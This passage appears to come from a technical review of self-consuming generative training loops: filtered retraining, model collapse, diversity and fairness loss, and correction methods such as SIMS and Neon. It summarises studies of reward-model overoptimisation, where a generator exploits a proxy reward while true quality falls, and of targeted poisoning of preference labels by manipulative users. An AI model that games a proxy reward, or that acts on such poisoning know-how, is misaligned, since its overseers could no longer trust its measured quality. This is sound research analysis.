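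The clearest reversal was in an estimate of how well the model accounts for real test images, which improved until about round 10 to 15 and then worsened, even while the FID was still improving. Adding 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 samples per round changed how fast the model improved, but after 50 rounds all three versions had a loss of about 111, against 92 for a model trained on all the real images (lower is better). The filter kept realistic-looking digits and rejected unusual ones, so a loop can produce sharper pictures while fitting the data less well. The experiment supports the general pattern more than the exact theorem, because this filter kept the best tenth of each batch, whereas the theory assumes fixed limits.

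The language test used SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, to summarise news articles over 15 rounds. Yi and colleagues first fine-tuned it on an eighth of the training articles. In each round, they kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written reference summaries. The score on test articles rose and then levelled off, while the score without filtering fluctuated around its starting value. The filter had access to the reference summaries and used the same word-overlap measure as the final test. The experiment shows that a good filter helps a language model over many rounds, but it doesn't test a biased one.

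### How many errors can a filter let through?

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how inaccurate a filter can be before it stops protecting a model. In their theory, a generator labels examples as one of two classes and gets a share p wrong. The filter keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. A new model then trains on whatever remains. With unlimited data, it becomes perfectly accurate if

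$$p<p_\star=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi},$$

and learns exactly the wrong labels if p is larger. The condition means that correct labels must outnumber wrong ones after filtering. For example, a filter that keeps 90 per cent of correct labels and 30 per cent of wrong ones has p* = 0.75. Even if 70 per cent of the generated labels are wrong, 56 per cent of those that survive are correct, and this is enough.

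Real tasks have no such sharp switch, but p* still predicted the results well. Feng and colleagues trained a network on 200,000 examples to calculate a small matrix's eigenvalues, the numbers that describe how it stretches space. They then trained new networks on the first network's answers. Without a filter, even 10 million answers produced a network worse than the original. A perfect filter nearly doubled the accuracy. The new network began to outperform the original at a p* of about 0.65, which corresponds to a filter that keeps every correct answer and about half of the wrong ones.

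The original network couldn't do this filtering itself. When it produced 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was within 1 per cent of the truth for 60.4 per cent of matrices. The answer it gave the highest probability was that close for only 19.2 per cent, slightly less than when it produced a single answer.

A stronger model is not necessarily a better filter. In a test on news summaries written by Llama-2, a fine-tuned Llama-3 wrote better summaries but filtered no better than random selection. Selection by Llama-2 worked better. Feng and colleagues explain that p* depends on how the filter's errors relate to the generator's, as well as on how accurate each is alone. They also note that Llama-2 was choosing among articles it had not trained on, and tended to choose easy ones. The gain came partly from the new articles, so a loop that reuses the same prompts might not produce the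 same gain.

All of this concerns a single round. Later rounds start with fewer errors, which should help, but the errors that remain are increasingly those the filter misses. Suppose 60 per cent of outputs are correct, 30 per cent have errors that the filter always catches, and 10 per cent have errors that it never catches. If the model learns to reproduce the filtered distribution exactly, then after one round 86 per cent of its outputs are correct and 14 per cent have errors that the filter never catches. Every output now passes, so further rounds can't remove those errors. A safety filter that always misses some kind of unsafe output would fail in the same way.

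### Overoptimisation

A filter that starts out accurate can also become inaccurate, because fine-tuning changes the outputs it scores. A reward model, for example, is trained on samples from an earlier model. As the generator moves away from that model, the reward model has to score outputs unlike any in its training data.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by letting a large reward model stand in for people. Its scores counted as true quality. They used it to label pairs of answers, trained other reward models on those labels, and optimised language models against them. As optimisation continued, the true score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling it followed

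$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where KL is the divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

If the model learns perfectly from the filtered outputs, repeated best-of-4 selection gives the same distribution as selecting once from a much larger batch, so a loop with a fixed reward model should follow this curve. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score over six rounds would be 0.64, 0.90, 0.99, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.88, while the filter's own score would rise in every round.

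Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true quality to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Random noise in the reward model does not explain the fall by itself, because under the simple assumptions they examine, true quality still rises, only more slowly than the filter's score.

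For reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model directly towards higher rewards, the curve was R(d) = d(α − β log d). Gao and colleagues used this to estimate the benefit of regularly training a new reward model on fresh human labels. If each of k rounds covers a distance d/k, adding the gains gives

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

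The additional gain is βd log k. This calculation assumes that α and β are the same for every new reward model and that distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues had not tested either assumption, and they expected the formula to fail for large k. The gain also depends on the new labels, so splitting the same optimisation into more rounds with the old reward model does not produce it.

### Retraining the filter between rounds

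Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this kind of repetition in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In each of four rounds, the latest language model answered 1,000 instructions, and a large reward model compared the answers in place of human judges. They trained a new small reward model on those comparisons, then used it to train the language model.

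Overoptimisation shrank with each round, as the reward models' scores moved closer to the true ones. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four. Training each reward model on all the labels collected so far worked best. Averaging the scores or weights of old and new reward models was no better than using the newest one alone, although combining them helped more when the reward models were larger.

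The starting point for each round also mattered. Restarting from the base model gave the most reliable results, because damage from one round could not carry over into the next. But every round then had to repeat the optimisation from the beginning, which limits how far the model can improve. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's model, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, partly because its outputs had become less varied. Starting partway between the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady gains, but the results remained worse than those from restarting, and the worst-damaged runs did not recover.

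The experiment confirms the direction of the 2022 prediction, but not its formula. With restarts, distances do not accumulate across rounds, so the improvement came from better reward models. The models were also small (410 million parameters for the language model and 70 or 160 million for the reward models), so three rounds is unlikely to be a general limit. For loops that fine-tune on filtered samples, the experiment implies that a new filter trained on the current model's outputs can correct errors that reusing the old filter would make worse.

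### Filters trained on part of the data

Some filters are inaccurate because their makers have only part of the data. For example, a hospital may have records only from its own patients and be unable to share them. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies a filter that keeps the samples closest to a local target. It proves that in a simple normal-distribution model, diversity falls to zero even if every round adds to the old data. Kazdan and colleagues had shown that adding to the old data prevents this when there is no filter.

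The variance shrinks at least as fast as a power law, t^(−ψ), where t is the number of rounds and ψ is larger for stricter filters. In one dimension, if the model is already centred on the target and the filter keeps the closest quarter of samples, ψ is about 0.97. The variance is then roughly a tenth of its original value after 10 rounds and a hundredth after 100. Accumulating data fails to prevent this because the original data becomes an ever smaller share of the total. Keeping reference data at a fixed share of each training set would prevent total collapse.

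Qiao and colleagues also ran ten rounds with image generators, after dividing the real images very unevenly among ten parties. Three standard filters used only each party's own images. The table compares them with random selection and with a method in which the parties calculate a shared reference without exchanging images.

| Selection | CIFAR-10: FID / recall | STL-10: FID / recall | CelebA: FID / recall |
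|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 / 0.48 | 95 / 0.53 | 96 / 0.28 |
| Closest to cluster centres | 102 / 0.40 | 89 / 0.53 | 87 / 0.48 |
| Closest to overall centre | 116 / 0.35 | 111 / 0.58 | 87 / 0.46 |
| Matching the spread of real features | 115 / 0.47 | 131 / 0.55 | 92 / 0.51 |
| Shared reference | 71 / 0.58 | 65 / 0.71 | 69 / 0.71 |

On CIFAR-10, all three local filters reduced diversity compared with random selection, and two also worsened the FID. On CelebA, a collection of faces, all three did better than random selection on both measures. A local filter can therefore do worse than random selection, depending on the data. The shared reference gave better results on all three datasets.

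### Manipulated choices

When a model is fine-tuned on the outputs that users choose, some users may choose dishonestly. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) added manipulators, a share of users who choose according to a different reward from honest users, to the choice model of Ferbach and colleagues. The generative model still moves towards what honest users want if the two rewards are positively correlated, but Wei and Zhang can't guarantee this if the correlation is negative.

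The loop can still succeed without that guarantee. For example, two classes of picture might differ in reward by one unit, with many candidates per choice and manipulators who want exactly the opposite of everyone else. Under Wei and Zhang's update formula, the better class takes over completely if manipulators make less than about 27 per cent of the choices. Between about 27 and 73 per cent, the model settles on a mixture, and above that the worse class takes over.

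Targeted changes to preference labels can do more damage than the same number of random ones. Wei and Zhang altered 20 per cent of the preference labels for CIFAR-10 images, where honest users liked aeroplanes most. When they chose which labels to alter for maximum effect, the model ended up generating mostly horses, ships and frogs, which were among the least preferred classes. Altering the same number at random weakened the model's alignment with users' preferences and made the results vary widely between runs. Targeted changes probably do so much harm because a reward model learns from the labels and applies the error to every image it scores.

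Mixing in real data moved the model's outputs back towards the mix of classes in that data, but not towards what users preferred. Image quality did not noticeably decline during the loop, so a developer who monitored only quality could miss the manipulation.

### Several models that share data

Even honest selection can backfire when models train on each other's outputs. In the experiment with warm and cool colours in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, each model's training data was half real and half selected images. The researchers then added 2,000 selected images to the first model's 8,000 training images per round, raising the selected share from 50 to 60 per cent. The first model's reward rose when no more than 30 per cent of its generated data came from the other model, but fell in a setting with a larger share. In that setting, too many of the extra images reflected the taste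 of the other model's users.

The paper also argues that feedback between models can reverse the effect of selection, even when the selected data pushes in a helpful direction. Its worked example for a model's own reward is weak evidence for this. The calculation is correct at the point where neither model would change, but repeated training would move away from that point, because one component of the error grows by a factor of 1.64 with each full exchange between the models. A simulation with normal distributions is better evidence. When coupling was strong, the second model's reward fell as the first received more selected data, although the direct effect on the second model alone would have raised it.

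## What happens to image quality over the rounds?

Researchers who study unfiltered loops mostly use FID, precision and recall to check whether the images still resemble real photographs, and this resemblance tends to decline over the rounds. Researchers who filter the output of text-to-image models usually check whether each image matches its prompt and looks attractive, and both qualities have improved over a few rounds. Images that improve in these ways may still come to resemble real photographs less.

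### Without a filter

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained a sequence of image generators, each from scratch. They trained the first on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs of faces, and each later one only on images made by the model before it. They called the resulting decline model autophagy disorder (MAD). A cross-hatched pattern in the faces grew stronger with each round, and by the fifth model, the FID had risen and both precision and recall had fallen. Diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step, declined in the same way on handwritten digits, which were illegible by the tenth model.

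Even one round can make image quality much worse. In *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*, Alemohammad, Humayun and colleagues took a generator trained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned it on 1.5 million of its own images. Its FID worsened from 2.56 to 6.07.

Most image generators have a setting that makes them produce more typical pictures, which look better but vary less. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* treats both this setting and hand-picking the best pictures as forms of sampling bias. With the setting on, precision rose over the rounds instead of falling, but recall fell faster than without it, and the FID still rose. The generated digits stayed legible, but by the tenth model only about one version of each remained, and recall was zero.

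The example of a repeatedly refitted normal distribution shows why the two kinds of quality separate. Sampling bias multiplies the variance by a factor b between 0 and 1 before the model draws each round's n points, so on average the variance shrinks by this factor in every round. At b = 0.7, only 17 per cent of it is left after five rounds. The random errors that make the mean drift shrink along with it. After T rounds, the expected squared drift is

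$$\mathbb{E}(\mu_T-\mu_0)^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(b+b^2+\dots+b^T\right),$$

where σ² is the original variance. With 1,000 points per round and b = 0.7, the typical drift never exceeds 0.05 standard deviations, however long the loop runs. Without the bias (b = 1), it reaches 0.32 standard deviations after 100 rounds. The biased model stays close to the truth because it loses its variety before it can drift far.

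A filter that favours typical-looking pictures pushes the model in the same direction, so convincing samples don't rule out a rising FID.

### How much real data keeps quality stable?

Alemohammad and colleagues also ran the loop with all 70,000 face photographs in every training set, alongside a growing pool of generated faces. Quality and diversity still declined, but more slowly. They concluded that a fixed set of real data delays the decline but can't prevent it.

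Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, after repeatedly fine-tuning diffusion models on faces and on CIFAR-10 for up to 20 rounds. The faces visibly degraded when the training set was entirely generated, but with half real and half generated data they looked about as good as those from a model that had continued training on real photographs alone.

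Their theory puts a figure on how much real data an unfiltered loop needs to converge to the best available model from a nearby start. With λ generated pictures for every real one, the condition is

$$\lambda\left(1+\frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right)<\frac12.$$

Here ε is the distance between the real data and the best model that the network can represent, while L and α describe how sharply the training objective changes around that model. For a network that can fit the data perfectly, ε is zero and the condition becomes λ < 1/2, which means that less than a third of the training set is generated data. In that case, with λ = 0.25, each round reduces the remaining error to about a third. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that violates it may still be stable.

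The safe amount of generated data varied in the experiments. An early version of the paper reported that the FID rose steadily once there was one generated picture for every five real ones. In the published version, training on CIFAR-10 stayed stable even with equal numbers of generated and real pictures, and training on faces stayed stable with fewer than one generated picture for every two real ones. The two versions trained for different lengths in each round, so the limit probably depends on details such as training length. The loop on faces that used half generated pictures was above the published limit, but its pictures looked fine, which suggests that people can miss a decline if they only look at samples.

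The results also depended on the type of model. For the main diffusion model, precision fell over the rounds and recall rose, whatever the share of generated data. Bertrand and colleagues saw the opposite pattern with another type of generator on CIFAR-10. An unfiltered loop therefore doesn't always lose diversity first.

The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In the face experiment of Alemohammad and colleagues, the generated pool kept growing, so the share of real photographs kept falling. They also ran too few rounds to tell whether the decline would continue or level off. In *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*, several of the same researchers later ran a simpler loop for 100 rounds, with 1,000 real points from a two-dimensional normal distribution in every training set. This fixed real data limited the rise in error but did not prevent it. The error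 levelled off at a height that depended strongly on how much generated data they added: 1.7 times the first model's error with 125 generated points, 2.5 times with 250, 4.0 times with 500 and 6.7 times with 1,000.

Adding new real data in each round works better. Alemohammad and colleagues found that image quality then settles at a level that doesn't depend on how good the first model was. A modest amount of generated data could even help, because it carried information from earlier real samples that were no longer in the training set. Stronger sampling bias reduced the amount of generated data that could be used before it did harm.

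### Three filtered rounds on a text-to-image model

*DreamSync* describes a filtered loop in which each round starts from the previous round's model. The researchers had Google's language model PaLM 2 write 28,250 prompts, with an average of 8.5 questions per prompt to check the images. One prompt asked for six baseball players, each holding a sheep, in a field of flowers. Its questions included how many sheep there were and whether the players were holding them.

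SDXL, an open text-to-image model, generated eight pictures for each prompt, and two other models scored them. A picture passed the first test if BLIP-2, which answers questions about images, gave the expected answer to at least 90 per cent of the questions for that prompt. If a prompt had nine or fewer questions, one wrong answer was enough to reject the picture. A picture passed the second test if VILA, which was trained on people's comments on photographs, gave it an aesthetic score of at least 0.6. If several pictures for the same prompt passed both tests, only the one with the highest aesthetic score went into the training set.

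The SDXL settings list 10,000 prompts per round, so each round's 2,000 to 3,000 training examples came from about 80,000 images. Fine-tuning on these examples took around four hours on four GPUs. The researchers stopped after three rounds because they saw "diminishing returns".

More than a quarter of the prompts yielded a passing picture in the first round. This share rose in later rounds but stayed at around 30 per cent or less. When the gains shrank, the filter was therefore still rejecting every picture for roughly seven prompts in ten, so the model had nothing to learn from on those prompts. Some were probably too hard for the model to get right in eight attempts. For example, when asked for the eye of the planet Jupiter, SDXL first drew a human eye. Its pictures gained more features of Jupiter with each round but never fully matched the prompt.

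The researchers also tested each half of the filter separately for one round. Together with the final scores, their results show how much the first round contributed:

| Filter | Rounds | Faithfulness to the prompt | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original SDXL) | 0 | 83.5 | 60.9 |
| Faithfulness only | 1 | 84.8 | 61.9 |
| Aesthetics only | 1 | 83.8 | 61.7 |
| Both | 1 | 84.7 | 62.8 |
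| Both | 3 | 85.2 | 64.3 |

Over three rounds, faithfulness rose by 1.7 points and aesthetics by 3.4. The first round accounted for 1.2 points of the gain in faithfulness and 1.9 points of the gain in aesthetics. A developer who cared only about faithfulness could have stopped there and kept most of the benefit, but the pictures' appearance kept improving over the next two rounds.

Filtering for faithfulness alone raised the aesthetic score about as much as filtering for aesthetics alone. The researchers suggest that pictures that match their prompts may also look better. The two filters' aesthetic scores differ by only 0.2 points, which is too little to show which filter improves appearance more.

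The gains also depended on the starting model. The older Stable Diffusion 1.4 gained 1.0 point in faithfulness and 0.3 in aesthetics, even though the researchers lowered the two thresholds to 0.85 and 0.5. On DSG, a separate test of 1,060 prompts, the filtered loop still raised this model's score by 1.2 points, while two reinforcement-learning methods lowered it by 1.7 and 2.0.

### Which of these gains did other judges confirm?

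The faithfulness scores above come from TIFA, a benchmark of about 4,000 prompts, with BLIP-2 answering the questions. BLIP-2 had also filtered the training pictures, as had VILA, which gave the final aesthetic scores. Either gain could therefore have come from pictures that suited these two scoring models. To check this, the researchers also used human raters, a different question-answering model (PaLI), and ImageReward, a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer.

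| What the test measures | Judge | Also used as a filter? | Original SDXL | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, TIFA prompts | BLIP-2 | yes | 83.5 | 85.2 |
| Faithfulness, TIFA prompts | PaLI | no | 90.1 | 92.0 |
| Faithfulness, DSG prompts | PaLI | no | 83.4 | 86.3 |
| Faithfulness, DSG prompts | people | no | 70.9 | 74.3 |
| Aesthetics | VILA | yes | 60.9 | 64.3 |
| Predicted preference, TIFA prompts | ImageReward | no | 0.88 | 1.02 |
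| Predicted preference, DSG prompts | ImageReward | no | 0.70 | 0.84 |

After three rounds, faithfulness on the TIFA prompts had risen by 1.9 points when measured with PaLI and by 1.7 when measured with BLIP-2. If the model had mainly learned to exploit BLIP-2's mistakes, the gain measured with PaLI should have been the smaller one, so there was no sign of overoptimisation in faithfulness.

The human study supports this. Three raters answered roughly eight detailed questions about each prompt's image, and the share of correct answers rose by 3.4 points. Faithfulness improved in every question category, including objects, their attributes and the relations between them.

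However, a smaller study found no difference. Three of the researchers compared pictures from the two models for 200 prompts and chose the one that matched the prompt better. The fine-tuned model scored 50.08 and the original 49.92, with ties counting half for each. All three agreed on only 42.5 per cent of the prompts, and for most prompts they said they couldn't tell. The researchers blame the broad question, which is hard to answer when a prompt has many parts. That is plausible, but it also means the improvement was too small to notice in a quick comparison.

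The evidence for the aesthetic gain is weaker. The raters answered questions about content, not beauty, and ImageReward's score reflects faithfulness to the prompt as well as appearance. The researchers noticed poorer textures and shadows in some pictures, including one of a bus that matched its prompt better after the loop but had a less convincing shadow. The average aesthetic score can rise even when some pictures have these faults.

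The DreamSync experiments did not measure how much pictures for the same prompt varied, how closely they resembled real photographs or whether unsafe pictures became more or less common. The instructions to PaLM 2 ruled out scary prompts, so the training set was also a poor test of safety. The experiments stopped after three rounds. In the 40-round experiment on handwritten digits, some measures improved for 10 to 15 rounds before they reversed, so three good rounds are weak evidence of what would happen over many more.

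### Using the model's own pictures as a bad example

Since fine-tuning on unfiltered output makes a model worse in a predictable way, a developer can use it to find out which direction to avoid. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* introduces a method of this kind called SIMS. The developer generates pictures, fine-tunes a copy of the model on them and keeps both versions. At each step of making a new picture, both networks estimate how to change the noisy image. If s₀ is the original model's estimate and s₁ the damaged copy's, SIMS uses

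$$s=s_0-\omega\,(s_1-s_0),$$

where ω sets how far to move away from the copy. Wherever the copy has drifted in one direction, the combined model goes in the other.

The method needs no filter. The 1.5 million generated pictures had raised the FID on ImageNet from 2.56 to 6.07, but when Alemohammad and colleagues steered the model away from those same pictures, the FID fell from 2.56 to 1.73. It also fell from 2.39 to 1.04 on small versions of the FFHQ faces and from 1.97 to 1.41 on CIFAR-10. Generating each picture takes about twice as much computation because two networks have to run.

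Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025), in *Neon*, removed this drawback by applying the same subtraction to the weights, which leaves a single network. With less than 0.5% extra training computation, their method lowered the FID of a strong ImageNet generator from 1.28 to 1.02. Just 1,000 generated images were enough to reach 1.05.

The explanation is sampling bias. Suppose that real photographs show cats and dogs equally often, but a model produces 60 per cent cats and its usual settings favour common outputs. The pictures it generates for training might then be 70 per cent cats, and brief fine-tuning on them might move the model to 65 per cent. Moving the model the same distance in the opposite direction gives 55 per cent, which is closer to the truth. Alemohammad and colleagues prove that this reversal works if the model is good enough and its settings favour common outputs. If the settings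 favour rare outputs, the reversal can do harm and ordinary self-training can help. When the team replaced the model's own pictures with artificially corrupted photographs, the FID did not improve, so the method depends on the model's own errors, not just on bad pictures.

A lower FID here can come from covering more of the real distribution, without each picture looking more realistic. This happened in the CIFAR-10 experiments with Neon, where precision fell steadily as the subtraction grew stronger, while recall rose to a peak near the setting with the best FID. For both methods, the strength of the subtraction was also chosen by trying different values and looking for the lowest FID, so FID was not an independent measure of the result, even though no filter had selected the pictures.

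For the same reason, a developer shouldn't simply combine this method with a successful filter. If the filtered pictures are better than the model's average, fine-tuning on them improves the model, and subtracting that change would undo the improvement.

Neon corrects the model once rather than over repeated rounds. SIMS performed well across 100 rounds in the two-dimensional test with 1,000 real points. With 125 generated points in each training set, its long-run error stayed at the first model's level, compared with 1.7 times that level under ordinary training. With 1,000 generated points, its error rose to 1.2 times the first model's level, compared with 6.7 times under ordinary training. These results use the best value of ω, and the test is far simpler than generating images.

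### Filtering by what the network has learned

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering*, tested SIMS in a five-round loop on images and found that its scores fluctuated and then deteriorated. Each round extrapolated from the previous round's already extrapolated model, so errors could build up. In the 100-round test, each round instead trained a new base model on data that included the original real points. The two results are therefore compatible, but the image experiment is a reason not to assume that a correction that works once will work repeatedly.

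Cai and colleagues propose a filter that uses the diffusion model's latent space, where the network represents images in compressed form. In a model trained on real images, pictures of different classes occupy fairly separate regions of this space. When the researchers passed generated pictures from successive rounds through the original model, the regions increasingly overlapped as the pictures lost some of the structure that distinguishes one class from another.

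The filter uses this observation to score each picture. The developer trains a classifier once, before the loop begins, to recognise the class of a real image from its latent description. In each round, the classifier scores every picture in the accumulated pool of real and generated images by how confidently it recognises the labelled class. The 1,000 pictures with the highest scores form the next training set. The classifier has only about 65,000 parameters, compared with 32 million for the diffusion model.

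In experiments on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CelebA faces, the filter kept quality stable over five rounds. On the digits and faces, it gave a lower FID than the other methods that used a fixed-size training set, while precision and recall were similar. Choosing 1,000 pictures at random from the same pool also prevented collapse, but the FID was higher.

Part of the benefit came from the filter recovering real images. If each round adds as many generated images as there were real ones at the start, real images make up only a sixth of the pool after five rounds, and about a sixth of a random selection. In tests on the digits, the filter selected a larger share of real images than random selection did, without labels showing which ones were real. Cai and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because developers often can't tell real images from generated ones in data collected from the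 internet. But this recovery makes the experiment weaker evidence that the filter can pick out the best generated images. A loop that trains only on the model's latest output would have no real images to recover.

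## What happens to diversity, and can it be kept?

A text-to-image model can lose diversity in three ways. Pictures for different prompts can come to look alike, for example if every scene gets the same golden lighting. Pictures for the same prompt can also become too similar, so that every bicycle is red and faces left. Finally, a group of people can become rarer, as when the prompt "a doctor" almost always produces a man. These losses can occur separately. For example, a model could draw equal numbers of male and female doctors but give all the men the same face and all the women the same face.

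Measures that pool pictures from many prompts mix variety between prompts with variety within them. If φ is a numerical feature of a picture and c is the prompt, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\varphi)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(\varphi\mid c)\bigr]+\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\varphi\mid c]\bigr).$$

The total variation in a model's pictures is the average variation within a prompt plus the variation between the prompts' averages. If every prompt produced one fixed picture, the variation within prompts would be zero, but the total could still be large because cats look different from bicycles. To detect this loss, a developer has to generate several pictures for each prompt and compare them with one another. Detecting a shrinking group requires a separate count.

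### Rewarding one class, or none in particular

Ferbach and colleagues counted the images in each class in their experiments on CIFAR-10, which contains 50,000 training photographs in ten equally common classes. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images, simulated users chose 2,500 of them, and the model trained on those. The simulated users chose using a reward from a classifier that labels 92 per cent of test images correctly. The model took no prompts, so the results concern only the balance between classes.

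In one experiment, the reward was five times a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane. Over ten rounds, aeroplanes replaced the other nine classes, as the theory predicts.

In another experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it assigned to the most likely class. This reward doesn't specify a preferred class, but the classes still became increasingly unequal as the average reward rose. When the researchers mixed in two real images for every selected one, the classes stayed roughly even, and the reward still rose before levelling off. The theorem that limits how far such a loop can drift covers this mixture only if users choose between two images at a time, so real data may protect the balance under wider conditions than the theorem guarantees.

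### Why a neutral filter can shrink a group

A filter can shrink a group without any information about groups if it tends to score other groups higher. Suppose a model draws ships and cats equally often. The classifier is fully confident about 60 per cent of the ships but only 20 per cent of the cats, perhaps because cats appear in more varied poses. It is 80 per cent confident about all the other pictures. If the reward is five times the confidence, the pictures it is fully confident about get one unit more than the rest. If users choose among many candidates, the share of ships rises from 50 per cent to 60, 68 and 72 per cent over three rounds, and eventually to 75 per cent.

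Cats remain in this example because some of them earn the highest reward. But the remaining cats are all easy to recognise, so there is also less variety among them. If the classifier's confidence never reached 100% for any cat, all the cats would eventually disappear.

The same can happen when people choose the outputs. Ferbach and colleagues point to the Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a set of human ratings used to train a reward model that selected images for the LAION-Aesthetics datasets. According to its documentation, the raters were mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. If their tastes differ from other people's, a loop that uses their ratings will compound the difference.

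Even without a deliberate filter, training on model outputs can make groups more unequal. *Data Feedback Loops* finds that the growth of bias is closely linked to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. For example, if 70 per cent of the nurses in the data are women, a model that samples faithfully will keep that share, but one that always gives the most likely answer will make every nurse a woman, and the next model will learn from those outputs. Keeping only the highest-scoring samples also stops the outputs from behaving like samples from the training data.

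In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) found that accuracy, fairness and the representation of minority groups declined over successive models when earlier models' outputs entered later models' training sets.

Ordinary quality measures can miss such losses. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) repeatedly further trained language models on synthetic text, using Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies. Differences between demographic groups grew well before the usual signs of collapse, even as the models got better at predicting text. The effect was strongest when models trained repeatedly on their own outputs.

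### Two filters in turn

A model's outputs are often selected twice. The company chooses what to train on, and users then choose which of the new model's outputs to share, some of which end up in the next training set. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) analysed such a loop in *The Alignment Game*, using the K-choice model used by Ferbach and colleagues.

If the company and the users give their highest reward to the same outputs, only those outputs survive, so agreement does not protect diversity. If their favourites partly overlap, only the overlap survives. For example, if the company gives top marks to all pictures without text and users give top marks to all funny pictures, the model ends up making only funny pictures without text, even though users like funny pictures with text just as much.

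If no output is a favourite of both the company and users, then by the paper's theorem only the company's favourites survive, and users' choices decide which of them remain. This result depends on how strongly users' choices affect the next training set. If every round applied both selections in full, with many candidates each time, the two rewards would add up. A picture that scores 1.0 with the company and 0 with users would then lose to one that scores 0.9 and 1.0. In the other two cases, adding the rewards gives the same survivors as the theorems.

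The experiments don't settle this point. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, with the company and the users each preferring answers of a certain length. When both wanted exactly four words, the average length reached four within ten rounds. When users wanted five or six words and the company's range did not overlap with theirs, the average settled at around four. The paper gives the company's range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. Four words is a compromise that suits neither party if the first range is right, but it is the company's preferred length closest to the users' range if the second is right.

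Falahati and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem. Whenever the two parties have different favourites, no loop of this kind can have all of these properties:

- Full coverage: some outputs that only the company rates highest remain indefinitely, and so do some that only users rate highest.
- Symmetric influence: swapping the two parties' rewards does not change the final result.
- Independence from the start: any two original models that can produce every possible output lead to the same final result.

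A developer who wants to keep both sets of favourites and give both parties equal influence therefore has to accept that the original model affects the result.

### Choosing between two filters at random

The same team found a way to keep both sets of favourites. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), each choice uses only one of the two rewards, picked at random. The loop uses reward r₁ with probability q and r₂ otherwise. With many candidates per choice, one round gives

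$$\frac{p_{t+1}(x)}{p_t(x)}=q\,\frac{w_1(x)}{\bar w_1}+(1-q)\,\frac{w_2(x)}{\bar w_2},$$

where w₁ and w₂ are e raised to the power of each reward, and the bars mark their averages over the model's current outputs. Applying two filters in turn multiplies their effects, so an output has to do well with both. Choosing between them at random averages their effects, and an output can survive by doing very well with one.

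Dividing by these averages also protects a region of outputs that has become rare. Suppose only one region scores well on r₁, and it makes up a share a of the model's outputs. Choices that use r₁ then always select from this region, so each of its outputs becomes q/a times as likely and the region's share rises from a to q. If q were 0.5, a region that had shrunk to 1 per cent would return to 50 per cent in one round. With only K candidates per choice, recovery takes longer, because an output can become at most K times as likely in each round.

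In practice, each reward also gives some credit to the other region, which Falahati and colleagues call leakage. Let Δ₁ be the gap between the highest value of r₁ and its values in the region that r₂ favours, and define Δ₂ the other way round. If each region contains the outputs within ε of the highest reward, the leakage factors are

$$\kappa_1=e^{-(\Delta_1-2\varepsilon)},\qquad \kappa_2=e^{-(\Delta_2-2\varepsilon)}.$$

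If outputs outside both regions die out and the first region's share settles at a value a strictly between 0 and 1, then

$$\frac{q-\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_1}\le a\le\frac{q}{1-\kappa_2},$$

with the limits capped at 0 and 1. As the gaps grow, the leakage vanishes and a approaches q. Neither region can disappear if q is above κ₁ and 1 − q is above κ₂.

If every output within a region has the same rewards and the leakage κ is equal in both directions, the update rule has an exact solution:

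$$a=\frac{q(1+\kappa)-\kappa}{1-\kappa},$$

or zero if this is negative. The table shows what happens to a preference that decides 30 per cent of the choices.

| Gap between the regions, in units of reward | Leakage κ | Range allowed by the bound | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0–76% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0–47% | 7% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 19–35% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 26–32% | 28% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 30% | 30% |

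A minority preference therefore survives only if it differs enough from the majority's. If the gap is one unit, the minority preference must determine more than about 27 per cent of the choices, the same threshold as for manipulators who want the opposite of everyone else. If it determines only 10 per cent, the gap must be at least 2.2 units.

The result is also consistent with the impossibility theorem. With q = 0.5, both parties have equal influence and both regions survive, but the outputs within each region keep the proportions they had in the original model, so the final result still depends on the starting point.

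### When random choice fails to keep both

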